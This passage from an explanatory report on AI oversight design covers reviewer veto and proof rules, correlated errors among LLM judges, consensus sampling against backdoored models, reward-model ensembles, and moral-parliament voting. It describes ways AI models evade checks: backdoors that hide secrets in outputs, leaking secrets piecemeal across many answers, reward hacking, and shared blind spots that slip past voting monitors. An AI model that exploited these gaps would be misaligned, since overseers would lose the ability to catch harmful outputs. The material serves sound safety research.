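| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 18 | 41 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini rejected 18 of its own correct answers, but it then gave the same answer again in 15 of those cases. The three answers it changed all became wrong. If it had abandoned all 18, its final accuracy would have been 43%, which is worse than with no review. The power to send an answer back did little harm here because the proposer could ignore bad advice. (The six-point gain from self-review may be due to chance, but the gain from gpt-oss-20b is statistically significant.)

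Detecting an error is also easier than correcting it. Gemini caught 41 of its 48 wrong answers but fixed only nine. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that between 53% and 94% of revisions were wrong, depending on the model and the test.

### Two rules for the same advice

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested a reviewer that could replace proposals. Agents can also adopt such rules without a designer. The AI evaluation group METR reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident developed their own hold and veto conventions.

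Each of Ali's tasks had seven options, and the correct choice was the best of those that satisfied a protected constraint. A proposal could therefore be correct, violate the constraint, or satisfy it without being the best. For every task, Ali gave a language model one proposal of each kind to review.

Ali then applied two rules to the same review. Under *broad authority*, the reviewer's recommendation took effect whenever the software could read it. Under the *proof requirement*, it took effect only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the constraint and that the replacement satisfied it. Software checked these claims against the task's data and kept the original proposal if the proof failed.

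Each of the two domains had 96 tasks. In the spatial tasks, seven simulated people each had an ideal policy, and the constraint limited how far the chosen policy could be from one protected person's ideal. The best compliant policy was the one with the smallest weighted total distance from all seven ideals. In the portfolio tasks, each option was a set of public projects that had to stay within a budget and reach enough of a protected group. The best compliant portfolio was the one with the greatest public benefit.

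The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, both in compressed form. They are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the error rates may not carry over to stronger reviewers. The following counts are each out of 96:

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled under broad authority | Breaches replaced with the best option only under broad authority | Suboptimal proposals replaced with the best option only under broad authority |
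|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | 85 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial | Mistral | 85 | 0 | 6 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | 57 | 2 | 49 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | 39 | 0 | 84 |

The proof requirement spoiled no correct proposals. Ali points out that this follows from the rule, since no reviewer can prove a breach that doesn't exist. The experiment measures how much the rule protects correct proposals from these reviewers, and how many improvements it prevents. With broad authority, Mistral found the best portfolio in 84 of the 96 cases (87.5%) where the proposal was compliant but suboptimal. The proof requirement ruled out all of these improvements.

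Most of the damage in the spatial tasks seems to come from the second duty, comparing several compliant policies. Reviewers didn't have to do this in an earlier test, where only one option satisfied the constraint. In that test, reviewers with broad authority spoiled only eight of 96 correct proposals with Qwen and five with Mistral.

A reviewer with broad authority also introduced breaches. With equal numbers of the three kinds of proposal, requiring proof raised the share of compliant outcomes in the spatial tasks by 7.6 percentage points for Qwen and 1.0 for Mistral, and in the portfolio tasks by 28.5 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral.

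However, the proof requirement does not give the reviewer a veto. If the reviewer proves a breach but recommends another non-compliant option, the harmful proposal still goes ahead. If there is a safe default outcome, a designer could let proof of a breach block the proposal, and require proof of a compliant repair only when the reviewer wants to replace the proposal.

Asking reviewers for more evidence can reduce the share of breaches they repair. When Ali required the reviewers to report one more figure, the total distance for the recommended policy, 38 of Mistral's 288 responses became unreadable. An unreadable response leaves the original proposal in force, even if that proposal is a breach. The share of breaches that Mistral repaired fell from 100% to 85%.

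### Retain, replace or escalate

The original form always asked reviewers for a recommendation, which may have encouraged them to change something even though they could recommend the existing proposal. In a follow-up on 48 of the spatial tasks, Ali therefore told reviewers to retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate the decision if they couldn't verify the comparison. Under broad authority, only an explicit choice to replace took effect.

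| Proposal (48 of each) | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Kept all 48 | Replaced all 48 with worse options |
| In breach | Kept 19, made 27 compliant | Made 47 compliant |
| Compliant but suboptimal | Kept all 48 | Replaced 46, including 30 with the best option and 5 with a breach |

With the original form, Qwen had spoiled 39 of the same 48 correct proposals and Mistral 43. The new options stopped Qwen from spoiling correct proposals but also led it to leave 19 breaches in place. Mistral did slightly worse. Adding the proof requirement did not change Qwen's results. It stopped Mistral from spoiling any of the 48 correct proposals, but also prevented its 30 improvements.

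Neither model escalated in any of the 288 reviews. Escalating would not have protected anyone in this experiment, because the original proposal would have stayed in force. In Besanson's system, by contrast, an escalation holds the order until a person decides.

Models of this size do escalate in other settings. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict outcomes such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, then asked whether to act on the prediction or escalate it. By their estimate, Mistral Small 24B escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 85%, while Qwen3.5-9B did so only when the stated accuracy was about 56%.

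If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B how much worse a wrong action was raised its share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%. Also letting it reason at length raised the share to 79%. Ali had switched off Qwen's extended reasoning, which may partly explain the absence of escalations.

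Models can fail to use a cautious option even when they can detect that it applies. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 150 factual claims that a dataset labelled as having conflicting evidence. The instructions told them to answer "conflicting" when the evidence conflicted, but they chose one side for between 21% and 48% of the claims. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was mixed, two of the models identified the conflict in about two thirds of the claims where they had chosen one side. Xu didn't independently check the dataset's labels, so some of the one-sided answers may have been right.

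### How the mix of proposals decides the better rule

The proof requirement helps with correct proposals and hurts with suboptimal ones, so its overall value depends on how often each kind occurs. Let c, b and s be the shares of proposals that are correct, in breach and suboptimal. Let E be the change in the rate of best outcomes when the designer replaces broad authority with the proof requirement, measured separately for each kind. The overall change is

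c × E(correct) + b × E(breach) + s × E(suboptimal).

Suppose 60% of portfolio proposals are correct, 10% are in breach and 30% are suboptimal. Using Ali's measurements in percentage points, the overall change for Qwen is

0.6 × 59.4 + 0.1 × (−2.1) + 0.3 × (−51.0) = +20.1.

For Mistral it is

0.6 × 40.6 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × (−87.5) = −1.9.

The proof requirement is much better with Qwen as the reviewer and slightly worse with Mistral, although the proposals are the same. Ali also calculates the share of correct proposals above which the proof requirement is the better rule, assuming no breaches. In the portfolio tasks, this threshold is 46.2% for Qwen and 68.3% for Mistral. In the spatial tasks, it is 2.3% and 6.6%, because the reviewers rarely found the best policy. Improving the proposer therefore strengthens the case for requiring proof, while improving the reviewer may weaken it.

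Ali also let each model write its own spatial proposals and then review them. Qwen produced 8 correct proposals, 14 breaches and 74 suboptimal proposals, while Mistral produced 4 correct proposals, 3 breaches and 89 suboptimal proposals. Most of the suboptimal proposals favoured the protected person more than the constraint required. The formula predicts a change of +5.8 points for Qwen and −2.1 for Mistral, and the measured changes were +6.3 and −2.1. Mistral's change is a difference of two tasks out of 96, which could easily be chance. A different prompt could also produce a very different mix of proposals.

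The formula treats a breach and a suboptimal choice as equally bad. In the follow-up, Mistral turned 30 of the 48 suboptimal proposals into the best option and five into breaches. Broad authority is therefore worse even for these proposals if a breach is more than six times as bad as a missed improvement, and much worse at the ratio of 1,000 used in earlier examples. This calculation leaves out 11 cases in which Mistral swapped one suboptimal option for another.

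Ali suggests a mixed design, in which a reviewer could correct provable breaches by itself but would need a person or another vote to approve any other improvement. This could recover some of the lost improvements, but Ali didn't test it.

### What a reviewer can prove

Breaches were easy to prove in these experiments because all the relevant figures were in a table. But software that can check a claimed breach against a table can also find the breach without a reviewer, so the language model contributes only a suggested repair. A proof requirement is more useful when a breach is hard to find but easy to confirm. For example, a reviewer might search a long program for an input that makes it crash, and anyone could then confirm the fault by running the program on that input.

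Many real duties are harder to check, and people may disagree about what they require. The proof requirement also protects only what the designer wrote into the constraint. If a portfolio meets its budget and coverage targets but would flood a neighbourhood, the reviewer can't replace it. The rule that de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested has the same weakness, because it counted only checkable objections.

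Evidence can instead be statistical. O'Hare (2026), in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule*, describes companies that share a published rule for accepting items such as electronic parts, but hold private test records that show where the rule is too lenient. A company can add an exception that rejects more items if the exception corrects more of its records than it gets wrong, by a large enough margin, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A neutral body works out the change to the shared model from the company's stated exception rather than accepting a ready-made change. In one test on synthetic data, this evidence requirement lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, probably because it also kept out some correct exceptions.

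The designer also has to decide who must supply the proof. In Ali's experiment, a proposal went ahead unless the reviewer proved a breach. In the methods that Krasowski and colleagues compare, the system acts only if it can verify that the action is safe. If a safety module suspects a danger but can't identify a fault, the proposal goes ahead under Ali's rule but is blocked under the other. When a missed harm would be much worse than a false block, the proposer should therefore have to prove that the action is safe.

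## Similar models that vote on safety and miss the same dangers

A designer who doesn't want to rely on a single reviewer can use several and choose the blocking number, the number of objections needed to stop a proposal. Suppose five members each miss 10% of harmful proposals and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent:

| Blocking number | False blocks, as share of safe proposals | Missed harms, as share of harmful proposals |
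|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |

Requiring two objections instead of one cuts false blocks by a factor of ten, and the group still misses fewer than one harmful proposal in 2,000. If one proposal in a hundred is harmful, requiring three objections is best when a missed harm is up to about 260 times as bad as a false block. Requiring two is best from there up to about 45,000 times, and giving each member its own veto is best only above that.

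### One blind spot, several members

These low rates of missed harm hold only if the members err independently. In that case, three members that each miss 10% of harmful proposals will all miss the same one only 0.1% of the time. But suppose half of each member's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, such as a type of attack that their training data didn't cover. All three then miss the same 5% of harmful proposals, and their independent errors on the rest add only about 0.01 percentage points. This makes the joint rate about fifty times higher, and adding more members with the same blind spot can't bring it below 5%.

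For the five members in the table, the same blind spot raises missed harms to 5.00% at a blocking number of 1 or 2, and to 5.13% at 3. If false alarms stay independent, giving every member a veto still blocks 22.6% of safe proposals but now prevents hardly any more harm than requiring three objections.

To detect the shared blind spot, a developer has to run all the members on the same harmful proposals and count how many proposals every member misses. Testing the members separately won't reveal it, because each misses 10% with or without the blind spot. With 200 test proposals, three independent members would probably have no joint misses, while three with the shared blind spot would have about ten.

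### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with about 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they came from the same developer or, on the first leaderboard, shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for these shared features.

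These rates can't be read directly as rates of joint misses. A yes-or-no safety vote has only one wrong answer, so two members that are both wrong always agree. The important measure for a veto is how often they are wrong about the same proposal.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven developers made mistakes on the same questions. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 51 pairs, all nine models were wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

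The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Accuracy-weighted voting and other standard methods closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. The log-odds weights described earlier have the same limitation, because they assume independent errors. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

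A common way to summarise this loss is to ask how many independent members would provide as much information as the group. For *n* members, the usual estimate is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the members always err together. Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 2.6.

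Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that pick the better of two responses. The following results come from 300 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
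| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| All eleven | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three models in the third row come from competing companies, but their majority vote was slightly less accurate than the average member. On a more general set of 400 pairs, all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The invented blind spot above implies a correlation of 0.47 between members' misses, which is no more extreme than what Hossain and colleagues measured in this group.

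On the general set, choosing models from different companies hardly made their errors more independent. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different developers and 0.40 between the three Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07. A weaker model can therefore be a useful extra member, though it makes more errors. A majority vote of all eleven judges scored 91.5% on the general set, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

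Some of the measured correlation could come from mislabeled pairs. When a label is wrong, every judge that chooses correctly is counted as wrong, so accurate judges seem to err together. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the labels and found that the correlation barely changed, but they did this with the small models, whose many real errors would hide the effect. The majority votes in the table also differ by only a few pairs.

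Judges whose votes have a low average correlation can still fail together. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues reversed selected labels to simulate a subgroup of judges that fail together. The average correlation among all ten judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the formula implied that they had become more independent, but their majority decisions had become less reliable. Directly counting the cases that judges miss together avoids this problem.

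A majority vote can reject a correct answer that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Giving each model a veto would preserve a lone correct warning that a majority vote overrules, but it would also cause more false blocks.

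### Consensus sampling

Some dangers, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image or a deliberate weakness buried in a long program, are practically impossible for the members to find by judging a finished proposal. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares how likely each model was to produce the output. If one model often produces an answer that the others would almost never give, the answer is suspect even if nobody can find anything wrong with it.

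The designer has *k* models, assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, and allows up to R attempts. For each prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it generate an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would have given exactly this answer.
3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and accept the answer with a probability equal to this ratio.
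4. If the answer isn't accepted, start again. After R failed attempts, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose there are three models and the designer assumes that two are safe. If each model would give an answer 1% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm accepts it. Now suppose one model gives an answer containing a hidden credit card number 90% of the time, while the other two would each give that answer 0.01% of the time. The ratio is then about 0.0003, so the algorithm accepts the answer roughly once in 3,000 tries.

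The number *s* works much like a blocking number. If *s* is 1, any model can veto an answer by giving it a probability of zero. If *s* is 2, it takes two such models to rule the answer out. With three models and *s* still at 2, a single zero lowers the chance of acceptance to 75% when the other two models give the answer equal probabilities.

Let a model's *risk* be the probability that it gives an unsafe answer to a particular prompt. Kalai and colleagues prove that

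risk of the combined system ≤ R × average risk of the *s* safest models.

In the proof, the chance of generating a given answer in any one attempt is the average of all *k* probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance ratio gives the average of the *s* lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average for the *s* safest models. Adding up these probabilities for all unsafe answers over at most R attempts gives the bound.

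For example, suppose the three safest of five models have an average risk of one in a million. With *s* set to 3 and *R* to 10, the system's risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the other two models always try to cause harm. The designer doesn't need to know which models are safe or be able to recognise an unsafe answer.

The theorem doesn't assume that the models err independently, but it also doesn't guarantee that the system will be safer than its safest members. If all five models miss the same danger, the system can miss it too. This makes the method better suited to backdoors, which are hidden triggers for harmful behaviour, than to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models, but the same jailbreak often works on many models.

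### When the models have too little in common

The algorithm abstains by default, and the bound counts abstaining as safe, so an algorithm that always abstained would satisfy the theorem but be useless. How often the algorithm answers depends on the *overlap* between the safe models. To find the overlap of two models, take each possible answer, find the lower of the two probabilities the models assign to it, and add these up. If one model outputs "yes" 90% of the time and the other 80%, and both otherwise output "no", their overlap is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

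Kalai and colleagues prove that abstention becomes exponentially rarer as the number of attempts, R, grows, provided that most of the models are safe and the safe ones overlap. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9 to the power R, which is 35% for 10 attempts and 10% for 22. But the increase to 22 attempts also multiplies the bound on risk by 2.2.

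Overlap can be high for yes-or-no questions and other narrow tasks. For a long text, it may be close to zero even between two harmless models, because they would rarely choose the same words. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. They suggest, among other things, having large models write short hints for a small, trusted model, which then generates the answer. They leave testing this to future work.

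The consensus sampling experiment avoided the problem. It used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. The other two were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling gave no unsafe images in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of the trials when allowed one attempt and in none when allowed four. With so few trials, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%.

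The experiment also shows how a bad member can obstruct the others. The unsafe source gave every ordinary image a probability of zero, which halved the chance that an attempt would succeed. If *s* had been 1, the unsafe source could have forced the system to abstain every time.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less. It stores rejected answers, and after R failures it effectively flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the highest-scoring rejected answers. If the coin is fair, this halves the number of abstentions, but the answers returned this way failed the original test.

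The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time. Over thousands of prompts, the risk can become substantial, and a bad model could leak a secret in small pieces across many answers.

### Taking the lowest score from several reward models

Members that judge safety can also influence a model during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* learns from people's preferences to score responses, and training pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. After enough training, the language model may produce responses that the reward model overrates. The scores then keep rising while the real quality of the responses falls, which researchers call *over-optimisation* or reward hacking.

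One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. If three models give a response 9, 8 and 1, its average is 6 and its lowest score is 1. A second response that gets 5 from all three would lose to the first under averaging but beat it under the lowest-score rule. Each model has something like a veto, because the others can't raise the reward above its score.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the rule with five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement, both to label the training data and to measure the real quality of the responses. In some tests, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the data to imitate disagreement between people.

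The researchers first generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Using the lowest score from the ensemble prevented over-optimisation in these tests, but averaging the scores did not when the data contained wrong labels. With those labels, the ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

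The rule works only if at least one member doesn't overrate the response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that this condition often fails with real human preference data. They built 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five different pretraining runs and five rounds of further training on each. Ensembles from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one. On a summarisation task, responses chosen by averaging across different pretraining runs beat the original model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

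Even in the more diverse ensembles, the models shared weaknesses. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy shortened them and removed numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes highly, so even the lowest score was too high to act as a veto.

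Eisenstein and colleagues found that the lowest-score rule did worse overall than averaging or taking the median, although it did slightly better than averaging with small models on the summarisation task. They also point out that reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero point, so their scores may not be comparable. If one member scores everything two points lower than the others, it may set the lowest score, and so decide the result, almost every time. The researchers adjusted the training to keep the scores on a common scale.

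The two studies used reward models with at most about 3 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to today's much larger ones. More recent experiments still find shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems with the average score from four evaluators, each from a different developer. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average score kept rising. The experiment tested averaging, so it doesn't show whether using the lowest score would have worked better.

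*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging the scores of more reward models can reduce reward hacking by bringing the combined score closer to the true one. But averaging removes only errors that differ between models, so a mistake they all learn from the same data remains.

Shared errors also matter more during training than an ordinary test would suggest, because training rewards the language model for finding whatever the whole ensemble overrates. Two reward models might disagree about most bad responses and share only one rare mistake, but the language model could still learn to exploit that mistake constantly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different seeds or models doesn't guarantee different errors once optimisation begins. Developers therefore need to check for joint misses again on the responses that the trained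 model produces.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the lowest-score idea to a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) instead proposes a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores with their probabilities, and a single formula that derives the reward from them. Such a model could indicate uncertainty about an unusual response without relying on differences between ensemble members' scores, but it would still miss a danger if it gave a harmful response a high score with little uncertainty.

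## A moral parliament and the member with the most votes

Setting weights by accuracy requires correct answers to test the members against, and we have no such answers for moral theories. Someone may be unsure whether to judge acts by the welfare they produce or by strict duties, and no experiment will settle the matter, but they still have to act. Philosophers call this problem *moral uncertainty*. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*, suggests imagining a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

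Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop the idea with the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner and divides her confidence among four theories:

| Theory | Kira's confidence | Dinners it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of humans and other vertebrates counts | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals counts, including clams | 10% | Lentil curry |
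| Eating pork is always wrong | 20% | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

If Kira follows the theory she is most confident in, she eats the pork pie, although she is 60% confident that eating it is wrong. The result also depends on how she counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions of it, and 10% confident in egoism. Each version of utilitarianism has only 9%, so egoism has the most seats and decides everything.

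Kira could instead choose the dinner most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine at 50%. But that ignores how strongly each theory opposes the alternatives. Delegates from three of the theories would object strongly to the pork, and those from one to the clams. Nobody would object strongly to the curry, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose it.

### A majority with no reason to trade

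Whether the delegates compromise depends on the voting rule. Suppose theory X's delegates hold 51% of the seats and theory Y's hold 49%, and they disagree about two issues. Winning issue A is worth 1 to X's delegates and 9 to Y's. Winning issue B is worth 9 to X's delegates and 1 to Y's.

| Outcome | Value to X | Value to Y |
|---|---|---|
| X wins both issues | 10 | 0 |
| X wins issue B, Y wins issue A | 9 | 9 |
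| X wins issue A, Y wins issue B | 1 | 1 |
| Y wins both issues | 0 | 10 |

Under majority rule, X's delegates win both issues with barely more than half the seats, which makes X a dictator. They would lose 1 by giving up issue A, and Y's delegates can't offer anything in return because their votes never change a result.

### Bargaining as if by lottery

Newberry and Ord tentatively favour *proportional-chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the delegates vote without bargaining, X has a 51% chance of winning each issue, so the expected values are 5.1 for X and 4.9 for Y. About a quarter of the time, each theory wins only the issue it values at 1.

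Both sides now have a reason to trade. If X's delegates vote with Y on issue A and Y's delegates vote with X on issue B, each theory gets 9 for certain. Even a small party can trade, because every vote changes the odds.

A real lottery would take place after the bargaining and use the delegates' final votes. This differs from a rule called *random dictator*, which picks one voter at random and follows that voter's preferences without any bargaining. In Bostrom's version, which Newberry and Ord adopt, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This avoids the risk that a lottery will select an option almost everyone opposes. Real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but these delegates are imaginary, so a philosopher can stipulate that they don't.

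The imaginary lottery can still leave a small party with nothing. If Y has only 4% of the seats, its votes on issue B are worth 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 to X, so X's delegates would give up at most 36 percentage points of the vote on issue A for them. Y could therefore raise its share of the vote on issue A from 4% to 40%. That would give Y a 40% chance of winning the issue in a real lottery, but Y still loses if the option with the most votes wins.

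A minority also gets nothing when the only issue has two options and no compromise is possible. The 51% majority then wins, whatever the delegates believe about the lottery.

Bostrom gives the example of someone who assigns 10% probability to total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total happiness, and 90% to egoism. He suggests this person might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

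### How much to decide at once

Trades are possible only if the parliament considers several issues together. If it held separate lotteries on issues A and B, the expected values would stay at 5.1 and 4.9, although the trade would be better according to both theories. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that deciding issues separately can produce a sequence of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than another available sequence. Settling every decision of a lifetime in one session would prevent this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament.

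Majority votes can also form a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of seats. One ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the parliament's votes on each pair don't produce a consistent ranking of all three.

Political theory also has no agreed design for an ideal parliament that philosophers could borrow. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an attempt to formalise the model through open online collaboration, calls it "under-specified".

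### Domination through larger numbers

The main alternative to a parliament is *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, which multiplies each theory's value for an option by the person's confidence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. In the example with 51% and 49%, this method produces the compromise without any bargaining. Y wins issue A because 0.49 × 9 is more than 0.51 × 1, and X wins issue B for a similar reason.

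But this works only if the two theories' numbers are on the same scale. A theory may imply that one difference is nine times as important as another, but that doesn't fix the units. If we write Y's values as 9,000 and 1,000 instead of 9 and 1, Y's priorities are unchanged, but Y now wins both issues with 1% of the seats. Even on issue B, its weighted value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, compared with 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 for X.

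Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that the choice of scale can determine which moral theory dominates. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while average utilitarianism divides the total by the number of people. The total view decides almost every real question about population size if we assume that the two theories agree about the stakes in a world with one person, but the average view does if we assume that they agree about a world with 10<sup>100</sup> people. Either theory can dominate even when someone has much more confidence in the other.

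A theory can also dominate by assigning enormous stakes to a choice. Suppose someone has one-in-a-million confidence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10<sup>100</sup> lives. If their other theories place the same value on a life, that person must not lie even to save billions of people. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*.

### Giving theories an equal say

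One response is to *normalise* the theories, which means rescaling their values before adding them. The simplest method sets every theory's best option to 1 and its worst to 0. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject this method with the example of Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Equalising the ranges makes lying as bad under the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are under the utilitarian one, so Sophie has to tell the truth.

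They propose equalising the *variance* instead, so that a few extreme options don't determine the scale. For each option, the normalised value is

(value − mean value) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how far a theory's values typically lie from their mean.

In an invented case, a person divides their confidence between two moral theories that rank 100 options. The strict theory permits 50 and forbids 50, with a difference of 1 between the two groups. The graded theory puts 49 options at +1, 49 at −1, one at +100 and one at −100. Equalising the theories' ranges makes the strict theory's difference 100 times as large as the graded theory's ordinary difference between +1 and −1, so the strict theory can prevail in an ordinary disagreement with about 1% of the person's confidence. Equalising the variances instead reduces the factor to about 14 and raises the confidence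 needed to about 6.6%.

For theories X and Y, variance normalisation cancels any change of units. Each theory wins the issue it cares about more as long as it has more than 10% of the seats. If one theory has less than that, the other wins both issues.

The case for variance starts from a theory that rates all options equally and so has no influence on the decision. The standard deviation measures another theory's ordinary geometric distance from this one, so equal distances represent an equal say. But other distance measures lead to different methods, including the range method that fails for Sophie. A separate argument from voting power also supports variance, if the power of a vote includes how much the result matters to the voter.

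The most basic objection is that fairness is owed to people, not to theories. If a theory implies that most decisions have low stakes, rescaling it to match the others misrepresents it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether giving theories an equal say is any guide to how the theories really compare. They still think it could help avoid fanaticism or combine theories that have no common scale.

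Normalisation can also make a choice depend on an option that nobody would pick. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally:

| Proposal | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
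| Eradicating a disease that affects humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If the grant-maker has equal confidence in both theories and equalises the variance across the available proposals, eradicating the disease wins when the rat research is not among them. Adding the rat research stretches the first theory's scale so much that differences among the other proposals count for less, and cash transfers narrowly win. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across proposals that no other proposal beats outright, which would exclude the rat research.

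Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer to normalise across every decision the person might face. They show that normalising within each decision can produce circular choices. It also prevents a theory from treating some decisions as more important than others. But they admit that the broader method is much harder to use, because it requires a probability for every set of options the person could encounter. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with them on the problem, describes the search for a principled method as, in a certain sense, a failure.

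### The Nash bargaining rule

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid the need for a common scale by adapting a rule from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a *disagreement point*, the outcome that applies if the theories' representatives fail to agree. For theories X and Y, with confidence p and 1 − p, the rule chooses the option that maximises

(gain to X)<sup>p</sup> × (gain to Y)<sup>1 − p</sup>,

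where each gain is the option's value to that theory minus the value of the disagreement point. Multiplying all of Y's values by 1,000 multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change which option wins.

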